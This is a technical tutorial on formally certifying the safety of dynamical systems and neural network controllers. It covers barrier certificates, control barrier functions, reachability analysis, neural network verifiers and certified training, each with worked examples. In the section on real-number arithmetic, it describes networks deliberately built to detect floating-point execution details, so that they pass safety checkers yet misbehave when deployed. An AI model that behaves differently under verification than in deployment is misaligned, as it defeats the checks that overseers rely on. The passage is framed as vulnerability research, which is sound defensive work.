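In the 1940s, Mitio Nagumo proved that whether a system stays in a safe set depends only on its behavior at the set's boundary. If a smooth function h is zero or more exactly on the safe set, and its gradient is nonzero at the boundary, then the system stays in the set if and only if h is not decreasing wherever h = 0; inside the set, h may rise or fall.

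*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) uses a similarly relaxed condition for discrete steps: if B is at or below a fixed threshold now, it must still be so after the next step. Under this condition, a system is safe if and only if it has a certificate. A certificate implies safety by the same induction argument as before. Conversely, if the system is safe, let B be 0 at every state the system can reach from its starting states and 1 everywhere else. This B meets every condition.

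That certificate is useless in practice, because writing it down requires knowing all the reachable states, which is the original problem. Software has to search instead among functions it can handle, such as polynomials of a certain degree or small neural networks. Stan and colleagues point out that a safe system may have no invariant of the kind the software is searching for. A failed search is therefore not evidence that the system is unsafe.

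### Allowing temporary increases with k-induction

Some systems repeatedly move towards danger and away from it again, as a swinging load does. A simple function B may then rise for a step or two before it falls. Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, use certificates that allow such increases. They choose a number of steps k and a maximum increase ε per step, and require the following:

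1. B is zero or less at every starting state.
2. B is greater than (k − 1)ε at every forbidden state.
3. From any state where B is at most (k − 1)ε, one step raises B by at most ε.
4. From any state where B is zero or less, B is no higher after k steps than it was before them.

The fourth condition ensures that B is zero or below after every k steps. B rises by at most ε on each of the k − 1 steps in between, so it never exceeds (k − 1)ε and the system never reaches a forbidden state. For k = 1 there are no steps in between, and the conditions amount to those of an ordinary barrier certificate.

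Suppose a system has two state variables, x and y, and each step replaces x with 2y and y with 0.4x. Both start between −1 and 1, and neither may ever go above 2 or below −2. Let B be the larger of |x| and |y|, minus 1. From x = 0, y = 1, the next state is x = 2, y = 0, so B rises from 0 to 1 and the ordinary condition fails. After two steps, however, both variables are 0.8 times what they were. With k = 2 and ε = 1, B passes. (For k = 2, as Wooding and colleagues note, the third condition need only hold where B is zero or less.)

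An ordinary invariant also exists here. It is the union of the square of starting states and the states one step later, which form a long, flat rectangle across the square. The advantage of k-induction is that a simple function can prove safety even when the invariant has an awkward shape.

Wooding and colleagues tried the method on three simulated systems. The hardest had two state variables and dynamics with exponential and trigonometric terms. With k = 2 and ε = 0.1, they found a certificate in the form of a network with only four hidden nodes. When they tested the same function against the ordinary conditions, the checker found a violation near one edge of the starting region. They conclude that only the relaxed conditions could give a valid solution, but the test shows only that this function fails the ordinary conditions. A different function might have satisfied them. They also report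 that k-inductive certificates generally took fewer rounds of training to find.

The relaxation makes checking harder because the checker has to analyse k steps of the dynamics at once, and the formula for the state after k steps gets longer and more complicated as k grows. Wooding and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not remove the existing limits on the size of system a checker can handle.

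### Control barrier functions

A barrier certificate is a statement about one controller. A control barrier function is a statement about the machine: at every state in the safe set, some available action is good enough. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, also replaced the rule that the margin may never shrink with a milder one. Let h be a function that is zero or more exactly on the safe set, and write ḣ for its rate of change. Then h is a control barrier function if, at every state in the set, some available action achieves

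ḣ ≥ −γh

for a fixed positive number γ. The margin may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left of it. The general definition replaces γh with any increasing function of h that is zero when h is zero.

This is enough because the product e^(γt)h never decreases. Its rate of change is e^(γt)(ḣ + γh), which the condition makes zero or more. So h at time t is at least h(0)e^(−γt), which is never negative. With γ = 1 per second, a margin of 20 metres is still at least 7.4 metres after one second and 2.7 metres after two.

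For the braking car, take h = d − v²/(2b) and let a be the deceleration the controller chooses, with b as the maximum. The distance d changes at the rate −v and the speed v at the rate −a. By the chain rule,

ḣ = −v + (v/b)a = −v(1 − a/b).

The condition ḣ ≥ −γh then becomes, for a moving car,

a ≥ b(1 − γh/v).

Inside the safe set, h is at least zero, so the right-hand side is at most b. Full braking therefore always satisfies the condition, which proves that h is a control barrier function on this set. The table gives the minimum braking at v = 10 m/s with b = 5 m/s² and γ = 1 per second.

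| Distance d (m) | Margin h (m) | Minimum braking (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | −5 (the car may accelerate at up to 5) |
| 20 | 10 | 0 (the car may coast) |
| 15 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 12 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |

At run time, a safety filter can compare the learned controller's action with this minimum and correct it if necessary.

γ determines how early the car starts to brake. With γ = 0.1 it must brake at 4 m/s² while still 30 metres away, and with γ = 5 it may coast at 12 metres. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) warn in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* that setting this number by hand can make a system overcautious or unsafe. In exact continuous time every positive γ is safe, but a real controller acts at intervals. If γ is 20, the car is half a metre inside the boundary at 10 m/s, and the controller acts every tenth of a second, then the condition allows the car to coast,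 and it travels a metre and leaves the safe set before the controller can act again.

The milder rule does not exclude any set that a controller could keep safe, but finding a suitable h is the hard part. Ames and colleagues prove in the 2016 paper that if a closed loop stays inside a closed and bounded set described by a smooth h, then h satisfies the general form of the condition on that set.

#### Choosing h when the brakes are limited

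The specification itself, h = d, is the obvious candidate, but its derivative, ḣ = −v, does not include the braking force, because braking changes the distance only by first changing the speed. The 2019 survey describes a remedy that also uses the second derivative of h. With the simplest choice of constants, it gives the rule a ≥ 2v − d. A car at d = 20, v = 20 meets the method's starting requirements, but the rule requires it to brake at 20 m/s², four times the most its brakes can deliver. Even at full braking, the car needs 40 metres to stop, so it hits the wall.

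In a less drastic example from the 2016 paper, Ames and colleagues simulated a cruise control that had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car ahead, with no limit on the wheel force. The simulated car kept its distance but exceeded the usual comfort limits for braking and acceleration. They then derived two barrier functions that account for limited force, a complicated one with the largest possible safe set (ignoring rolling resistance) and a simpler one with a smaller set. They called the general problem of designing a barrier function under such limits an open question for systems in which the action affects the safety measure only indirectly.

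The 2019 survey describes one practical way to build h, which is to use a backup manoeuvre such as braking hard or swerving. The value of h at each state is the smallest clearance the machine would have if it started the manoeuvre there and continued it forever. Wherever h is zero or more, the manoeuvre itself is a safe action, so the set of these states is control-invariant. Proving that h is a control barrier function requires some further technical conditions. For the car, the clearance is d and the manoeuvre is full braking. The clearance is smallest when the car stops, so h is again d − v²/(2b). The size of the safe set depends on the manoeuvre, and gentler braking would give a smaller set.

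The 2016 paper uses the same pattern for lane keeping. The car's centre may be at most 0.9 metres from the middle of the lane, and h is the sideways room that remains after the car has stopped drifting. If the car drifts outwards at 1 m/s and can slow the drift at 2 m/s², it needs 0.25 metres to stop drifting, so it is in the safe set if it is at most 0.65 metres from the middle.

#### Errors in the model

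The controller computes ḣ from a model of the dynamics, so an error in the model becomes an error in the safety condition. If the car's brakes deliver only 4 m/s² when the controller requests 5, the true ḣ at 10 m/s under full braking is −2 metres per second, but the model predicts zero. *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions* (Taylor, Singletary and colleagues, 2019) studies this problem with a Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. Its safety function h limits how far and how fast the vehicle may tip. When the mass and electrical properties of the simulated vehicle were changed by up to 15% without updating the controller's model, the controller could no longer keep the vehicle within the safe set.

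The 2019 survey shows that if suitable actions also exist outside the set, the condition drives the system back towards it, because a negative h has to rise. The braking car does not have this protection, because outside its safe set the formula requires more than full braking.

### Lyapunov functions and regions of attraction

A Lyapunov function proves that a system with a fixed controller stays within a set and, unlike the methods so far, also proves that the system settles at a target state. It is a function L that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard theorem for discrete steps. Suppose the dynamics are Lipschitz continuous and, for some number c, L decreases at every step from any state with L ≤ c other than the target. Then the set of states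 with L ≤ c is a *region of attraction*, meaning that a system that starts there stays there and converges to the target.

The set is invariant because if L starts at or below c, it can never rise above c. The system converges to the target because L keeps falling and, with continuous dynamics, cannot level off anywhere else. Berkenkamp and colleagues compare this to walking downhill to the lowest point.

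In the doubling example, suppose the controller chooses u = −1.5x, limited to the range from −1 to 1, and let L = x². From x = 0.9 the system moves to 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.15, and L falls at every step. From x = 1, the strongest correction gives 2 − 1 = 1, so the system stays there. The states 1 and −1 belong to the largest control-invariant set but not to the region of attraction.

The difference here is only two points, but it can be large. A drone that patrols in a circle may be safe without ever settling anywhere. The shape of L can also exclude many states. If L is the squared distance from a target in the middle of a corridor 100 metres long and 2 metres wide, the largest set L ≤ c that fits inside is a circle with a radius of 1 metre. Ames and colleagues make the related criticism in the 2019 survey that a Lyapunov function makes every smaller level set invariant too, which is more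 than safety requires.

The additional guarantee is useful when a machine must recover from disturbances, because a system pushed to another state within the region returns to its target. Berkenkamp and colleagues use it for this reason, and consider a learning system safe as long as its controller can still bring it back. They say that suitable Lyapunov functions are generally hard to find, but that the total energy of a mechanical system is a good first candidate. For example, a pendulum with friction loses energy until it hangs still.

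### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the margin by which a state survives, which the deletion algorithm does not record. Let c(x) be the clearance in state x, which is negative if the specification forbids x. The *value function* V(x, t) is the smallest clearance the system will have over the next t seconds, starting from x, if the controller acts as well as possible. If V(x, t) is negative, the controller cannot prevent a violation within that time.

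On the grid, the calculation starts with V₀ = d and repeats the rule

Vₖ₊₁(x) = the smaller of c(x) and the best Vₖ among the possible next states.

For the state d = 5, v = 3, the values are 5, 2, 0 and −1. The value becomes negative in the third round, when the deletion algorithm also removes this state. It then stays at −1, which means even the best driver would end up one square inside the wall.

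In continuous time, a differential equation takes the place of the repeated rule. *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (2026) gives it in this form:

0 = min{ c(x) − V, −∂V/∂t + H }, with V(x, 0) = c(x)

H is the fastest rate at which any available action can increase V from the current state, or the slowest rate of decrease if no action can increase it. The first term ensures that V never exceeds the present clearance. The second describes how V falls as the controller looks further ahead. For the braking car, the solution after a long enough time is V = d − v²/(2b). One can check this with the earlier formula −v(1 − a/b), whose largest value over all permitted braking is zero, at a = b, so H is zero and looking further ahead no longer changes V. The dynamics appear in the equation only through H, so a method that learns the dynamics from data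 can use its estimate there.

Once V has stopped changing, the states with V ≥ 0 are the largest control-invariant set within the permitted states. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) therefore calls V the least conservative certificate available for the system.

The method can also account for disturbances by treating them as an opponent that minimizes V while the controller maximizes it. *MADR* (2025) explains that a positive value then means the system can avoid failure under every disturbance within the assumed limits. On the earlier road, a slope can reduce the car's braking deceleration by up to 2 m/s². This lowers the value at d = 15, v = 10 from 5 to about −1.7, so the state is no longer in the safe set.

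The standard way to solve the equation is to store V on a grid. With 100 points per variable, the car's two variables need 10,000 numbers. Six variables need a trillion, or about 4 terabytes at four bytes each, and thirteen need 10²⁶. This growth explains the practical limit that Derajić gives, and *From Space to Time* (2025) and *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) give about the same limit. A drone with three positions, three speeds, three angles and three rates of rotation has twelve variables.

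For larger systems, researchers train neural networks to approximate V, which introduces errors that a proof has to account for. Derajić limits one kind of error by making the network learn only the difference between c and V, which is never negative. For the car, this difference is the stopping distance. Even if the network learns the difference badly, a state inside a known obstacle never counts as safe. But if the network underestimates the difference, it can still label a doomed state as safe. Derajić trained these approximations for systems with up to 13 variables and calls them barrier candidates because they still need a proof.

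### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it certifies | What one must know | How conservative the set is | How it scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor recursion | from every state in the set, some action keeps the system there | dynamics, available actions, permitted states | exact if it finishes; too large if one stops the deletions early | exponentially in the number of variables on a grid |
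| Barrier certificate | a fixed controller never reaches a forbidden state | closed loop, starting states, forbidden states | depends on the type of function; B may never rise | no grid needed in principle, but search and checking become hard |
| k-inductive certificate | the same | the same, over k steps | less strict for the same type of function | each check becomes harder as k grows |
| Control barrier function | every state in the set has a safe action | dynamics, limits on actions, a suitable h | depends on h; can be exact | cheap to apply, often hard to find |
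| Lyapunov function | a fixed controller stays in the set and reaches a target | closed loop, target state | leaves out safe states that do not converge, and often others | similar to barrier certificates |
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | the sign of V marks the largest safe set | dynamics, limits on actions and disturbances | exact apart from numerical error | about five or six variables on a grid |

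Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is usually the best choice for a machine with few variables and a good model, because it gives the largest safe set and a safe action for each state in it. For larger machines, an engineer usually must accept a smaller set, and a reliable backup manoeuvre is often the best starting point.

Alavi and colleagues study *monotone* systems, in which raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. This structure makes some large systems much easier to certify. In many traffic networks, more cars on one road do not lead to fewer cars on another. The braking car is also monotone if we measure its closeness to the wall instead of its distance, because a car that starts closer or faster will be at least as close and at least as fast at the next step. To check a box of states with d between 30 and 31 and v between 9 and 10, we therefore only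 need to check the corner d = 30, v = 10.

Alavi and colleagues prove that a safe monotone system always has a monotone certificate if every state with higher values than a forbidden state is also forbidden. Their program can then check the certificate at selected points, and under certain conditions the number of simulator runs grows in proportion to the number of variables. They certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000.

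Many systems are not monotone. Alavi and colleagues note that one can embed any system in a larger monotone one, but the larger system may include behaviour that the original cannot produce, so a proof for it may cover fewer starting states. The engineer also has to know that the system is monotone, because the guarantee holds only if it is.

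## Finding and checking certificates for neural network controllers

Few machines are monotone, and engineers can rarely write down an invariant for a neural network controller. They usually search for a certificate by trial and error with two programs, a learner that proposes certificates and a checker that tries to prove or refute them. Only the checker has to be sound, because a bad proposal wastes time but cannot produce a false proof.

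### The loop between learner and checker

The doubling example from the previous section is small enough that we can follow the loop by hand. In that example, x must stay between −10 and 10, and each step moves it to 2x + u. The controller is again u = −1.5x, with u limited to the range from −1 to 1.

This controller happens to be a neural network with two neurons of the common ReLU type. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, returns the sum if it is positive and returns 0 otherwise. The two neurons are

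p = ReLU(1.5x + 1)

q = ReLU(1.5x − 1)

The action is u = 1 − p + q, so the closed loop moves x to g(x) = 2x + 1 − p + q. For example, at x = 0.8, p is 2.2 and q is 0.2, so the action is −1 and the next state is 0.6.

Suppose x starts between −0.5 and 0.5, and the learner looks for an invariant of the form −c ≤ x ≤ c. The certificate is then B(x) = |x| − c, and the learner has to find c.

1. The learner proposes c = 6.4. The checker looks for a state that leaves the set and returns x = 6.4, which moves to 11.8.
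2. The learner halves its proposal to 3.2. The checker returns x = 3.2, which moves to 5.4.
3. The learner proposes 1.6. The checker returns x = 1.6, which moves to 2.2.
4. The learner proposes 0.8. The checker proves that no state leaves the set, and the loop ends.

Researchers call this counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. The certificate is often a neural network too. The learner trains it until its conditions hold at a sample of states, and adds each counterexample to the sample before training again. The learner can also adjust the controller while training the certificate, gradually turning a controller that has no certificate into one that does.

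The loop may never end, because repairing the condition at one state can break it at another. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, ran FOSSIL, an established program of this kind, on a linear system with eight state variables. FOSSIL succeeded in eight of ten attempts and needed an average of 17 rounds, each with up to 1,000 training passes. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, note that it is unclear which counterexamples to add and how many. Li and colleagues add that the method typically needs a specially designed starting point and that the network it produces may still be hard to verify.

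### Logical solvers and integer programming

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether any values of the variables satisfy a logical formula that contains arithmetic. To check the proposal c = 0.8, we use it to search for an x with |x| ≤ 0.8 and |g(x)| > 0.8. Any such x is a counterexample. If the solver shows that none exists, the invariant holds.

The solver can treat each neuron as a choice between "on", where the output equals the weighted sum, and "off", where it is 0. Once it has fixed these choices, only linear arithmetic remains:

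- With p on and q off, x lies between −2/3 and 2/3 and the next state is 0.5x, at most 1/3 in size.
- With both on, x is at least 2/3 and the next state is 2x − 1, at most 0.6.
- With both off, x is at most −2/3 and the next state is 2x + 1, at least −0.6.
- With p off and q on, x would have to be below −2/3 and above 2/3, which is impossible.

None of the four cases allows a violation, so the proof is complete.

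Mixed-integer programming turns the same choices into an optimisation problem. Each neuron gets an extra variable δ that must be 0 or 1. Over the set from −0.8 to 0.8, the weighted sum z = 1.5x − 1 lies between −2.2 and 0.2, and four inequalities describe the neuron q exactly:

q ≥ 0, q ≥ z, q ≤ 0.2δ, q ≤ z + 2.2(1 − δ)

The inequalities force q to be 0 when δ is 0 and to equal z when δ is 1. With similar inequalities for p, the solver finds that the largest possible g(x) is 0.6. The invariant allows a next state of up to 0.8, which leaves a margin of 0.2.

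Both methods are sound, and for ReLU networks with linear dynamics they are also complete. A car's steering dynamics are not linear because they involve sines and cosines. Some SMT solvers, such as dReal, accept these functions but allow a small numerical tolerance, so a counterexample they return may come close to violating the condition without actually violating it. Li and colleagues explain that logical solvers and integer programming usually scale poorly because they make little use of parallel processing on graphics cards, and that integer programming suits only relatively shallow networks.

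### Bounds and splitting

Bound propagation avoids the case distinctions by calculating a range that is guaranteed to contain the result. The simplest version uses intervals. For x between −0.8 and 0.8, 1.5x + 1 lies between −0.2 and 2.2, so p lies between 0 and 2.2. Similarly, q lies between 0 and 0.2. The action 1 − p + q is then between −1.2 and 1.2, and since 2x is between −1.6 and 1.6, the next state is between −2.8 and 2.8. The true range is −0.6 to 0.6, so the interval calculation is correct but too coarse to show that the next state stays within 0.8.

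Splitting the range into smaller boxes solves the problem. The table covers the positive half, and the negative half is its mirror image.

| x | p | q | Next state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.8 | 1 to 2.2 | 0 to 0.2 | −1.2 to 1.8 | split |
| 0 to 0.4 | 1 to 1.6 | 0 | −0.6 to 0.8 | proved |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0 to 0.2 | −0.4 to 1.2 | split |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 1.6 to 1.9 | 0 | −0.1 to 0.6 | proved |
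| 0.6 to 0.8 | 1.9 to 2.2 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.9 | split |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 1.9 to 2.05 | 0 to 0.05 | 0.15 to 0.55 | proved |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 2.05 to 2.2 | 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.25 to 0.75 | proved |

Four boxes on each side are enough. The intervals are so wide at first because the calculation treats 2x and u as independent, although both depend on x. It combines the largest 2x, which occurs at x = 0.8, with the largest u, which occurs at the other end of the range.

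The program alpha-beta-CROWN, the subject of the tutorial by Li and colleagues, keeps this connection by bounding each neuron with straight lines. If the weighted sum z lies between a negative number l and a positive number m, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ m(z − l)/(m − l)

for any α from 0 to 1. For q, with l = −2.2 and m = 0.2, the upper line is 0.125x + 0.1. For p, α = 1 gives the lower line 1.5x + 1. Substituting both into g(x) gives

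g(x) ≤ 2x + 1 − (1.5x + 1) + 0.125x + 0.1 = 0.625x + 0.1,

which is at most 0.6 for x up to 0.8. A mirror-image calculation gives at least −0.6. One pass over the whole range therefore proves what took eight boxes with plain intervals. For a network with many layers, the program works backwards from the output and replaces each neuron with a line, until it has a single linear bound in terms of the state.

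In larger problems these bounds are also too loose at first, so the program splits the boxes. One of its rules is to cut along the variable with the largest product of slope and width, because that variable contributes most to the spread. A graphics card can process tens of thousands of boxes at once. Before computing any bounds, the program searches for a violation by following the gradient from many starting points, since a single counterexample makes the rest unnecessary.

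The program accepts only boxes, but an invariant usually has a curved boundary. Li and colleagues therefore check a condition over a box that surrounds the invariant. For a barrier function h with a fixed controller, every state in the box must either have h < 0, which means it is outside the invariant, or satisfy ḣ ≥ −γh. For a control barrier function, every state must either have h < 0 or have an available action that satisfies the inequality. If the action enters the dynamics linearly, the best action is always at an extreme, so the program tests only the extremes, which for the braking car are full braking and full acceleration.

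A Lyapunov function's decrease shrinks to zero at the target, so a bound with any error cannot confirm a strict decrease close to it. For continuous-time systems, Li and colleagues exclude a small region around the target from the check, so the proof shows only that the system reaches that region.

### Following the reachable states

Forward reachability uses the same bounds but needs no certificate. It starts with a box that contains all initial states, calculates a box that contains every possible next state, and repeats. If no box contains a forbidden state, the system is safe for the number of steps calculated.

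Loose bounds accumulate error quickly. In the doubling example, x starts between −0.5 and 0.5 and the true range halves at every step. Plain intervals give ±1.75 after one step, ±6.125 after two and more than ±10 after three, so they fail to prove safety for even three steps. Both neurons keep a fixed state over the starting box, so linear bounds give exactly ±0.25 after the first step.

If a box of safe states contains every state the system can reach from it in one step, a system that starts in the box can never leave it, which proves safety for unlimited time. Chaudhury and colleagues used this test on a wheeled robot that had to drive to a goal. The box for step 23 lay inside the box for step 22, so the box for step 22 was an invariant.

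### What the checks cost

| Checker | Sound? | Complete? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT solver | yes | for ReLU networks with linear dynamics; otherwise up to a tolerance | can double with every undecided neuron |
| Mixed-integer programming | yes | for ReLU networks with linear dynamics | can double with every undecided neuron |
| Bound propagation, one pass | yes | no | similar to one gradient calculation in training |
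| Bound propagation with splitting | yes | with unlimited time, if the condition holds with some margin | number of boxes can grow exponentially with the state variables |
| Forward reachability | yes | no | one pass per step, with growing error |
| Search for violations | no proof of safety | no | low |

The table assumes exact arithmetic. In practice even a complete checker runs under a time limit and returns "unknown" when the limit expires.

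Verifying ReLU networks exactly is NP-complete, as Chaudhury and colleagues note. A proposed violation is quick to confirm, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. The problem is hard because each neuron can be on or off, so the 300 neurons in an ACAS Xu network have 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations. Most neurons stay on or stay off throughout a small box of inputs, so checkers can skip most of these combinations.

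Many stronger claims about hardness rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a basic problem of logic, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Arguments that exact verification must take exponential time can therefore no longer rely on the hypothesis. ReLU verification is still NP-complete, because that result never depended on it, and whether NP-complete problems have fast algorithms remains open.

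The refutation does not by itself make checkers fast. A running time of 2 to the power of √n, for example, would contradict the hypothesis, but for 10,000 variables it is 2¹⁰⁰ steps, more than any computer could carry out.

### Making the check part of training

A fast checker can fail to verify a safe controller because the checker's bounds are loose. Training can take this into account because linear bounds are differentiable, so the program can calculate how each weight in the network affects them. In *certified training*, the learner adjusts the weights to improve the worst-case bound over whole boxes of states instead of the result at single states. Li and colleagues report that, for a drone moving in a vertical plane, certified training produced a model that was five times faster to verify than one from the counterexample loop.

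Chaudhury and colleagues penalize large reachable boxes during training. They trained two controllers for the wheeled robot, one with a large penalty and one with a small penalty. The two drove almost identically, but the calculated boxes were much tighter with the large penalty. They also trained a controller with hidden layers of 24, 48 and 24 neurons for a drone model with six state variables, and showed that its reachable boxes avoid two obstacles for 20 steps. A penalty encourages a property but doesn't guarantee it, so they still have to check the finished controller.

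Kranzlmüller and colleagues remove the separate check. Their method trains a network B as a barrier certificate for a system whose equations are known. The training loss, the number that training tries to bring down to zero, has three parts:

1. the amount by which the lower bound of B over all forbidden states falls short of a small positive number;
2. the amount by which the upper bound of B over all starting states exceeds zero;
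3. for every piece of the boundary B = 0, the amount by which the upper bound on B's rate of change exceeds a small negative number.

Because the bounds cover every state in each set, a loss of zero proves that B is a valid certificate, whereas an ordinary loss of zero would show only that the conditions hold at the sampled states. The boundary, where B is zero, moves whenever training changes the network, so the program recalculates it each time by splitting the state space and discarding the pieces in which B provably has no zero.

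A certificate can be valid even when its loss is positive. In the doubling example, the set from −0.8 to 0.8 is a valid invariant, but plain interval bounds over the whole set exceed the limit by 2. Splitting the set into eight boxes eliminates this excess.

### How large a system can be

Kranzlmüller and colleagues tried their method on 13 test systems with two to nine state variables. It found a certificate for every system in all ten runs, taking 0.5 to 19 seconds on average. It was faster than FOSSIL on nine systems and slower on four. The certificates are very small networks, and the deepest one in a comparison of designs had two hidden layers of five neurons each.

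The perfect success rate depends on choosing suitable settings for each system. On the system with exponential terms, the simplest network never succeeded, and neither did the deeper ones when the program had only one round of splitting to locate the boundary.

Alavi and colleagues reached far larger systems in November 2026 by restricting themselves to monotone ones, and they also compared their method with FOSSIL.

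| System | State variables | Method | Time | Time for FOSSIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear test system | 8 | zero-loss training | 1.0 s | 47.7 s (8 of 10 runs succeeded) |
| System with exponential terms | 2 | zero-loss training | 19.0 s | 0.1 s |
| Population model | 2 | monotone certificate | 5.2 s | 47.5 s |
| Population model | 100 | monotone certificate | 10.1 s | no result in 12 hours |
| Road traffic | 1,000 | monotone certificate | 542 s | no result in 12 hours |
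| Oscillators on a power grid | 13,659 | monotone certificate | 787 s | no result in 12 hours |

The monotone method needed 13,666 simulator runs for its largest example. A competing method based on Lipschitz bounds needed a million runs for the population model with two variables, and ran out of memory at 50 variables.

The amount of computation depends on more than the number of variables. For a traffic model with two variables, the program needed 103,000 boxes when it looked one step ahead. For the traffic network with 1,000 variables, it looked up to 50,000 steps ahead, which reduces the number of boxes. A model of protein production with 1,000 variables took almost four hours. Alavi and colleagues do not guarantee that training will reach a loss of zero. Their result that the number of simulator runs grows only in proportion to the number of variables assumes that the number of boxes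 does not grow with the number of variables.

For systems without such structure, most proofs for neural controllers still cover only models with about a dozen variables or fewer. A drone's position, speed, tilt and rotation fit within that limit, but a camera image does not.

### What a successful check takes for granted

#### The model and the size of disturbances

A checker analyses equations or a simulator. Li and colleagues allow for disturbances such as wind by treating them as extra inputs. The engineer states how large the disturbances can be, and the checker covers every combination of state and disturbance.

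Suppose a disturbance can push x by up to 0.2 at each step in the doubling example. The next state is at most 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, so the invariant still holds. If the push is really 0.3 and always in the same direction, a system that starts at 0.8 moves to 0.9, 1.1, 1.5, 2.3, 3.9, 7.1 and 13.5. It breaks the specification after seven steps, even though the proof for 0.2 was correct.

#### Exact measurement of the state

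Most proofs assume that the controller receives the true state. If x is 0.8 but the sensor reads 0.5, the controller chooses −0.75 instead of −1, and the next state is 0.85, which is outside the invariant. A checker can treat sensor error as another bounded disturbance, and in this example the invariant tolerates errors of up to about 0.26. Cameras are harder to handle because their largest error is hard to state.

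#### A learned description of the state

Some controllers use an encoder, a neural network that compresses the full state, or an image of it, into a few numbers called the latent state. Certificates are easier to find for the latent state than for the full state. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows when a proof about the latent state also holds for the real system.

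Under their condition, a latent state counts as safe only if no unsafe real state maps to it. Suppose a robot moves along a wide corridor and must stay at least 1 metre away from a pillar that stands 5 metres from the entrance. If the encoder keeps only the distance from the entrance, every latent state between 4 and 6 metres has to count as unsafe, since the robot could be too close to the pillar. The robot can then never be proved safe while passing the pillar, even if it passes 3 metres to one side. An encoder that discards information the specification depends on therefore makes the verified set smaller. If an engineer labels those latent states safe anyway, the proof is wrong.

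The latent model must also predict the real system's movement closely enough. Lutkus and colleagues compare two routes to the next latent state: letting the real system move and then encoding the result, or encoding first and then using the latent model. Let ε be the largest difference between the two over all relevant real states, and let h be a latent barrier function with Lipschitz bound L. If the latent model guarantees that h keeps at least a fraction 1 − α of its value at each step, then the real system guarantees

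next h ≥ (1 − α)h − Lε.

If h is at least −Lε/α before a step, it is also at least −Lε/α afterwards, so the states that satisfy this bound form an invariant set. The set includes a strip where h is between −Lε/α and 0, and the latent states in this strip must also be safe. With L = 1, an error ε of 2 centimetres per step and α = 0.1, the strip extends down to h = −20 centimetres.

The weak point is ε, which has to be the worst-case error over real states. Lutkus and colleagues train an encoder that compresses the state of a cart with a balancing pole from four variables to two, but they minimise errors averaged over recorded data. A small average does not exclude a large error elsewhere. Bounding the worst case requires analysing the encoder and the real dynamics over the full state space, which brings back part of the difficulty that the latent state was supposed to remove.

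#### Real-number arithmetic

Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order of a calculation can affect its result. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001. Subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. Different processors and software libraries may add the same numbers in different orders.

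A checker can allow for its own rounding errors and still fail to bound the deployed network's output. Szász and colleagues demonstrated this by building networks that detect the order and precision of the calculations and change their behaviour accordingly. Such a network can behave badly on the machine that runs it even though it behaves well in the mathematics that the checker analyses. All the checkers they tested were vulnerable to such networks.

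They built these networks to deceive, so the result does not show how often rounding invalidates the proof for an ordinary controller. Rounding matters most when the network comes from an untrusted source or the proof leaves almost no margin. In the doubling example, the margin of 0.2 is far larger than any rounding error in two neurons. Szász and colleagues argue that guarantees for the deployed program require much more computation. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses this problem for certificates based on Lipschitz bounds.

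#### The time horizon

Some proofs cover only a fixed number of steps, K. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) chose this guarantee in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* because invariants have proved extremely hard to find beyond the simplest dynamics. They train the controller to stay safe for one step, then two, and so on up to K. At each stage they store the starting regions that came close to violating safety, so that later training does not undo earlier progress. They train additional controllers for any starting regions that still fail, and the vehicle's starting region determines which controller it uses.

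| Task | State variables | Steps proved safe | Best result of five other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a car in its lane | 3 | 80 | 8 |
| Steering a car past moving obstacles | 4 | 50 | 13 |
| Flying a drone in a plane, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 |
| Flying a drone in a plane, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 |
| Flying a drone in three dimensions | 12 | 15 | 4 |

The improvement is large, but the proofs cover only short periods. The drones act every 0.02 seconds, so 50 steps last one second and 15 steps last 0.3 seconds. A full run has 500 steps. Wu and colleagues tested 10 million starting points for that length and saw no violation. This is good evidence about typical runs, but it is not a proof. The proofs also concern small neural networks that approximate the vehicles' dynamics, with two layers of 6 to 16 neurons. Applying the proofs to a real vehicle would also require a bound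 on the difference between the vehicle's dynamics and the network's approximation.

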